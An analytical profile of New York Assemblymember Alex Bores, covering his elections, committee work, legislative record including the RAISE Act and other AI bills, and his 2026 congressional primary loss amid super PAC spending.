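Bores won the Democratic primary on June 28, 2022, by 439 votes.

| Candidate | Votes | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alex Bores | 3,207 | 28.6% |
| Adam Roberts | 2,768 | 24.7% |
| Russell Squire | 2,271 | 20.3% |
| Kellie Leeson | 2,225 | 19.9% |
| May Malik | 712 | 6.4% |

Bores won the nomination with less than 30% of the vote, because New York gives a party's Assembly nomination to whoever gets the most votes, with no runoff. New York City had begun using ranked-choice voting in 2021, but only for city offices. That system transfers the votes of eliminated candidates to their supporters' next choices. Bores might still have won under it, but he would have needed second choices from his rivals' supporters. Even Malik, who had quit the race, received more votes than the gap between Bores and Roberts.

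Bores watched the results with his club at a Mexican restaurant on Second Avenue. The West Side Spirit (2022) named a likely successor to his post as district leader four months before the general election, which was reasonable in such a Democratic district. On November 8, Bores beat the Republican, David Casavis, by 32,938 votes to 11,747, or 73.7% to 26.3%. About four times as many people voted in November as in the June primary, but in practice the 11,208 primary voters had already picked the district's next Assembly member.

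Bores ran in November as the candidate of both the Democrats and the Working Families Party. New York allows this and adds together the votes a candidate gets on each line. Leeson had held the Working Families nomination in June, unopposed. But Gotham Gazette explains that the party rarely runs its own candidates and mostly tries to influence Democratic primaries. Keeping Leeson on its line would have meant running her against the Democratic nominee.

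Under the state election law published by the New York State Senate, a candidate who seeks two parties' nominations and loses one primary may decline the other nomination. The party can then fill the vacancy by filing a certificate that names someone else. This is most likely how the line passed from Leeson to Bores. By 2024 he no longer needed a rival to give it up, because the New York Working Families Party (2024) included him in its list of endorsements.

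## Committee work and legislation in the Assembly

Bores took office in January 2023 as one of 150 Assembly members. By May 2026 the Assembly had passed about 30 of his bills, many of them unrelated to technology. The best known, the RAISE Act, became law in a weaker form than he wanted and made him a target for some of the AI industry's biggest political donors.

### His committees

Most bills in the Assembly go first to a committee that covers their subject and need its approval to reach a floor vote. The Speaker, Carl Heastie, appoints each committee's members and chair, according to Ballotpedia's *Election Law Committee, New York State Assembly*. Under rules published by the New York State Senate, the majority party gets the same share of each committee as it has of the whole chamber, with fractions rounded in its favor. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the Assembly, so Bores rarely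 needed Republican votes to move a bill, but he did need the support of the committee chairs, who are all Democrats.

Bores sat on the Committee on Consumer Affairs and Protection in both of his terms. The New York State Assembly's *2024 Annual Report* (2024) lists him as one of 11 Democrats and five Republicans on the committee, and BillTrack50's *New York Assembly Consumer Affairs and Protection Committee* lists him again in 2025. The committee handles bills on fraud, privacy and misleading sales practices. Its work in 2024 included two new laws, both sponsored by other members, on safety standards for e-bike batteries and on social media companies' terms of service.

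He was also on the Insurance Committee, most likely in his first term, since an undated member list on TrackBill includes people who had left the Assembly by 2025. He may have stayed on for the second. Assembly members usually sit on several committees, so these two were probably not his only ones.

Nily Rozic chaired Consumer Affairs, and there is no sign that Bores chaired any other standing committee, which would be normal for someone in his first two terms. He did co-chair the New York Future Caucus, according to Future Caucus' *Assemblymember Alex Bores*, and he describes it as bipartisan. A caucus is a group of like-minded legislators and cannot send bills to the floor.

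At least one of Bores's laws appears to have gone through a committee he sat on, since the Consumer Affairs Committee posted the signing of his telemarketing bill on its page. His bills on automatic subscription renewals and gift card scams also fit that committee's subject. He sponsored several bills on what health insurers must cover, including wigs for some patients and fertility treatment for people whose medical care could leave them infertile. Those bills would normally go to the Insurance Committee.

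### Telemarketers, mopeds and judges

Bores often says he "passed" a bill when he means that the Assembly passed it. A bill also needs to pass the Senate and get the governor's signature, so some of the bills he lists as passed never became law.

The telemarketing bill raised the maximum fine for telemarketers who break the state's rules. Joseph Griffo, a Republican, sponsored it in the Senate, and the Assembly passed it almost unanimously before Governor Kathy Hochul signed it, according to the New York State Assembly's *Recent News*.

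Another of Bores's early successes was a law that stops employers from using a contract to claim something a worker invented entirely on their own time and without the employer's equipment or trade secrets. Employers can still claim inventions that relate to their business. The law is therefore narrower than the description in Bores's official biography, published by the New York State Assembly, which credits him with ensuring that employees' inventions "remain their own intellectual property."

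In 2024 the state enacted Bores's bill requiring buyers to register mopeds at the point of sale, which was meant to reduce the number of unregistered mopeds on the streets. But registrations kept falling. Bores (2026) told constituents in *News From Assemblymember Alex Bores* that the data showed the problem was with renewals, not first registrations. He introduced a second bill that would make delivery apps check that their workers' mopeds have valid registrations. A third would make the apps consider riders' compliance with traffic laws when assigning deliveries. Bores deserves credit for checking the results and publishing them, but the first law evidently did less than he had hoped.

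Bores has tried to remove the limit that New York's constitution sets on the number of state Supreme Court justices. Despite its name, the Supreme Court is a trial court, and Bores blames the limit, which dates from 1846, for slow trials. Two separately elected legislatures must pass an amendment to remove it, and voters must then approve it. His biography says only that he "began the process" in his first term. He sponsored an amendment again in his second.

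The same biography says he passed a bill encouraging state agencies to consider cloud computing, or renting computing power and storage over the internet instead of running their own machines. It does not say whether the governor signed the bill, which would not require agencies to switch even if it became law.

Several of his other bills dealt with small problems. Prosecutors in New York must bring in a witness to verify business records before a grand jury, the panel that decides whether to indict someone. Bores gives the example of flying in a rideshare company's employee to confirm that a receipt is authentic. His bill would let the company do this in a sworn written statement, and he says it passed unanimously. So did a bill extending concussion information to four more youth sports, which he wrote with a student who had contacted his office. The Assembly also passed his bills for exit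 surveys of departing state employees and for a study of "smart guns," which only an authorized owner can fire.

His gene synthesis bill addresses a much larger risk: a customer could in principle obtain part of a dangerous virus from a company that makes DNA to order. Many of these companies already screen orders voluntarily, but Bores argues that this is not enough given the stakes. His bill would require both DNA sellers and makers of synthesis equipment to follow safety practices. Both houses had passed it by early June 2026. New York can't police every supplier in the world, but its rule could matter beyond the state if large companies chose to follow it everywhere.

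During his run for Congress, Bores introduced bills to limit the arrests ICE can make in New York and to deny state benefits to ICE agents who served under Trump. The bills are good evidence of his current views on ICE, but not of why he left Palantir in 2019.

### Sorting the AI bills

In a March 2025 interview for City & State's *Meet the computer engineer-turned-lawmaker crafting New York’s AI regulations*, Bores said he had about eight priority AI bills that session. He sorts such bills by whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about AI, whether they deal with near-term or long-term risks, and whether they cover AI in general or one specific use. He said most state bills nationwide were pessimistic and focused on near-term risks.

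The table applies his scheme to six of his bills. The time scales come from the interview. He called the consumer protection bill general, and the other scope entries follow from his definitions.

| Bill | What it would do | Time scale | Scope | Progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Consumer Protection Act | Set basic standards for AI that makes important decisions about consumers | Near-term | General | In committee in March 2025 |
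| AI Training Data Transparency Act | Make developers disclose the types of data they train on | Near-term | General | Introduced |
| Digital likeness bill | Strengthen people's rights over their name, image and likeness | Near-term | Specific | Introduced |
| Content provenance bill | Attach information about origin to images, audio and video | Near-term | Specific | In the governor's 2026 budget proposal |
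| RAISE Act | Set safety and reporting duties for the most advanced AI | Long-term | General | Signed in December 2025 |
| Strict liability bill | Hold developers responsible for harm without proof of fault | Long-term | General | Introduced |

All six are closer to the pessimistic side, since they restrict AI or guard against its misuse. Bores would probably object to that label. He compared AI to uranium, which can go into a bomb or a power station, and said safety standards are how people get the benefits. His most optimistic work with AI was using it to search the state's legal code for obsolete provisions. He and his staff checked the results by hand, and he introduced a bill to repeal the provisions, including one that still required people to conduct certain financial transactions by steamboat.

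Bores modeled the consumer protection bill on a 2024 Colorado law and did not expect it to advance far that session. He thought a rival bill from State Senator Kristen Gonzalez would probably move faster. The training data bill would require developers to disclose whether their data included copyrighted works or personal information, but they would only have to describe the kinds of data they used.

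The provenance bill reflects more of his own thinking. Software that tries to detect AI-generated images has to keep up with the software that makes them, so Bores would rather give people a way to prove where authentic images came from. He wants companies to use C2PA, an open standard for labeling files with a record of their origin, including whether AI made them. His bill would also require companies to preserve the record and display it to users.

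Bores estimates that tagging works only once 90% to 95% of content carries the tags, so that people learn to distrust anything without one. That level would be very hard for a single state to reach. Until then, people can infer little from a missing tag, because many real photographs won't have one. Hochul put a version of the bill in her 2026 budget proposal, and in May Bores expected some form of it to survive the negotiations.

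Bores sponsored the RAISE Act with State Senator Andrew Gounardes, and both houses passed it in June 2025. An earlier draft would have required independent audits of developers' safety plans. Hochul signed the bill that December after demanding changes that, Bores said in The New York Editorial Board's *Alex Bores on Housing, AI Regulation, and His Campaign for Congress* (2026), "did significantly water down the bill." He still called it the strongest AI safety law in the country. That claim became harder to maintain in July 2026, when Illinois enacted what Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish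 safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Bores has called the fines "massive," but the maximum for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue.

### Did his technical background help?

Bores told City & State that working in technology taught him how technology companies think and what their incentives are, and that he also understands the systems. He wanted to avoid rules that companies could not follow, so he showed drafts of the RAISE Act to the major developers and took account of their comments. He also said he had helped develop and deploy early versions of AI. He may have meant his time at Merlon, since Palantir was wary of AI when he worked there.

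His argument is most convincing for the AI bills. Someone without his background might well have proposed a ban on deepfakes and left others to work out how to detect them. He also took up AI safety before most state legislators had reason to think about it.

Bores's computer science degree doesn't explain the telemarketing fines or the grand jury bill. Many of the bills he got through the Assembly fix a narrow problem that he found or that someone brought to him, and few people had a reason to oppose them. Passing such bills takes persistence and a good staff, and his party's large majority also helps.

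### Counting bills

In his May 2026 newsletter, Bores wrote that he had passed "30 bills (and counting)" through the Assembly. That month he told The New York Editorial Board that the number was 32, including ten that year, and said this was about as many as all of Congress passed in 2023. The comparison is misleading because Congress's total counts laws, which had to get through both chambers and past the president, while his includes bills that only the Assembly had passed.

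He also contrasted his 32 bills with the seven passed by Micah Lasher, a fellow Assembly member and his main rival for Congress. Lasher took office in 2025, two years after Bores, but Bores also averaged more bills per annual session, eight to Lasher's three and a half. When an interviewer asked whether more bills are always good, Bores replied that his are.

The New York State Assembly's *Sponsored Legislation* lists 87 bills with Bores as prime sponsor (the legislator chiefly responsible for a bill) in 2025–26 alone, on subjects from live bait fish to a tax on land values. Most won't become law. That is common in Albany, where a legislator may introduce a bill to start an argument or show support for a cause.

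Bores says all 32 bills received at least one Republican vote, including a gun bill and one on gender identity. He presents this as preparation for Congress, where he would need the other party more than he did in the Assembly. Talking to Republicans about each bill is a good habit, but getting one vote from a party with 47 seats is an easy standard to meet.

According to Bores, in November 2025 the Center for Effective Lawmaking named him the most effective new legislator in New York City. Political scientists at the University of Virginia and Vanderbilt University run the center. They count the bills each legislator sponsored and track how far each bill got, from introduction through committee and a floor vote to becoming law. Major bills earn more credit than routine ones, and ceremonial bills earn the least. They then compare each legislator's score with the chamber's average.

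This is better than a raw count, because a legislator can't do well just by introducing dozens of bills that go nowhere. But the category Bores won covers only newcomers from one city. The method also gives full credit to laws that don't work well, such as the first moped law, and doesn't account for how much a governor weakened a bill before signing it. Nor does it count work on other people's bills or help for individual constituents. Bores's office says it resolved more than 325 constituent cases in his first two years. Later, his staff restored Medicaid services for a seven-year-old with cerebral palsy after city and state agencies had lost track of the child's case.

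Bores said that 12 of the 14 Assembly members who endorsed a candidate in the congressional race chose him over Lasher and the other candidates. That suggests that people who had worked with him thought well of him, though more than 130 members had not endorsed anyone. His critics have focused on AI regulation and Palantir, and have said much less about how he did his job in Albany.

He was probably one of the more productive new members of the Assembly. It is too early to say how much good most of his laws have done, especially the RAISE Act, which has not yet taken effect.

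### Re-election and the race for Congress

Bores had no primary opponent in 2024. That November he beat the Republican, Awadhesh Gupta, by 42,552 votes to 15,414, according to Ballotpedia. His 73.3% share was almost the same as in 2022. Because the district is so heavily Democratic, the result is weak evidence of what voters thought of his bills.

In October 2025 Bores entered the Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler, who was retiring from New York's 12th Congressional District, on the East and West Sides of Manhattan. Nadler endorsed Lasher. Leading the Future, the super PAC network behind the ads about Palantir, had pledged to spend at least $10 million against Bores, and by June 2026 it had spent more than $7.6 million. Its donors include Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI.

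OPB's *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats* (2026) reported that the attacks on Bores drew in groups linked to OpenAI's rival Anthropic on his side. Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple, committed $3.5 million to support him. Four super PACs spent about $6.5 million supporting Bores or attacking his opponents. He could fairly complain that wealthy donors were trying to make an example of him, but other wealthy donors had nearly matched their spending by the end.

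Lasher won the primary on June 23, and Bores came second. Bores had warned the month before that if he lost, members of Congress would conclude that trying to regulate AI could end their careers. Some may have concluded that. But it is hard to tell how much the ads contributed to his loss, since Lasher had Nadler's support and long experience in New York politics, and the ads also brought Bores money and national attention.

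Bores told constituents in his May newsletter that this was his final Assembly session. His term ends on the day the RAISE Act takes effect. By September he was trying to get Democrats to agree on an approach to AI through his new nonprofit, Who Decides. "Even the questions that are being asked are up for grabs," he told Gioino.
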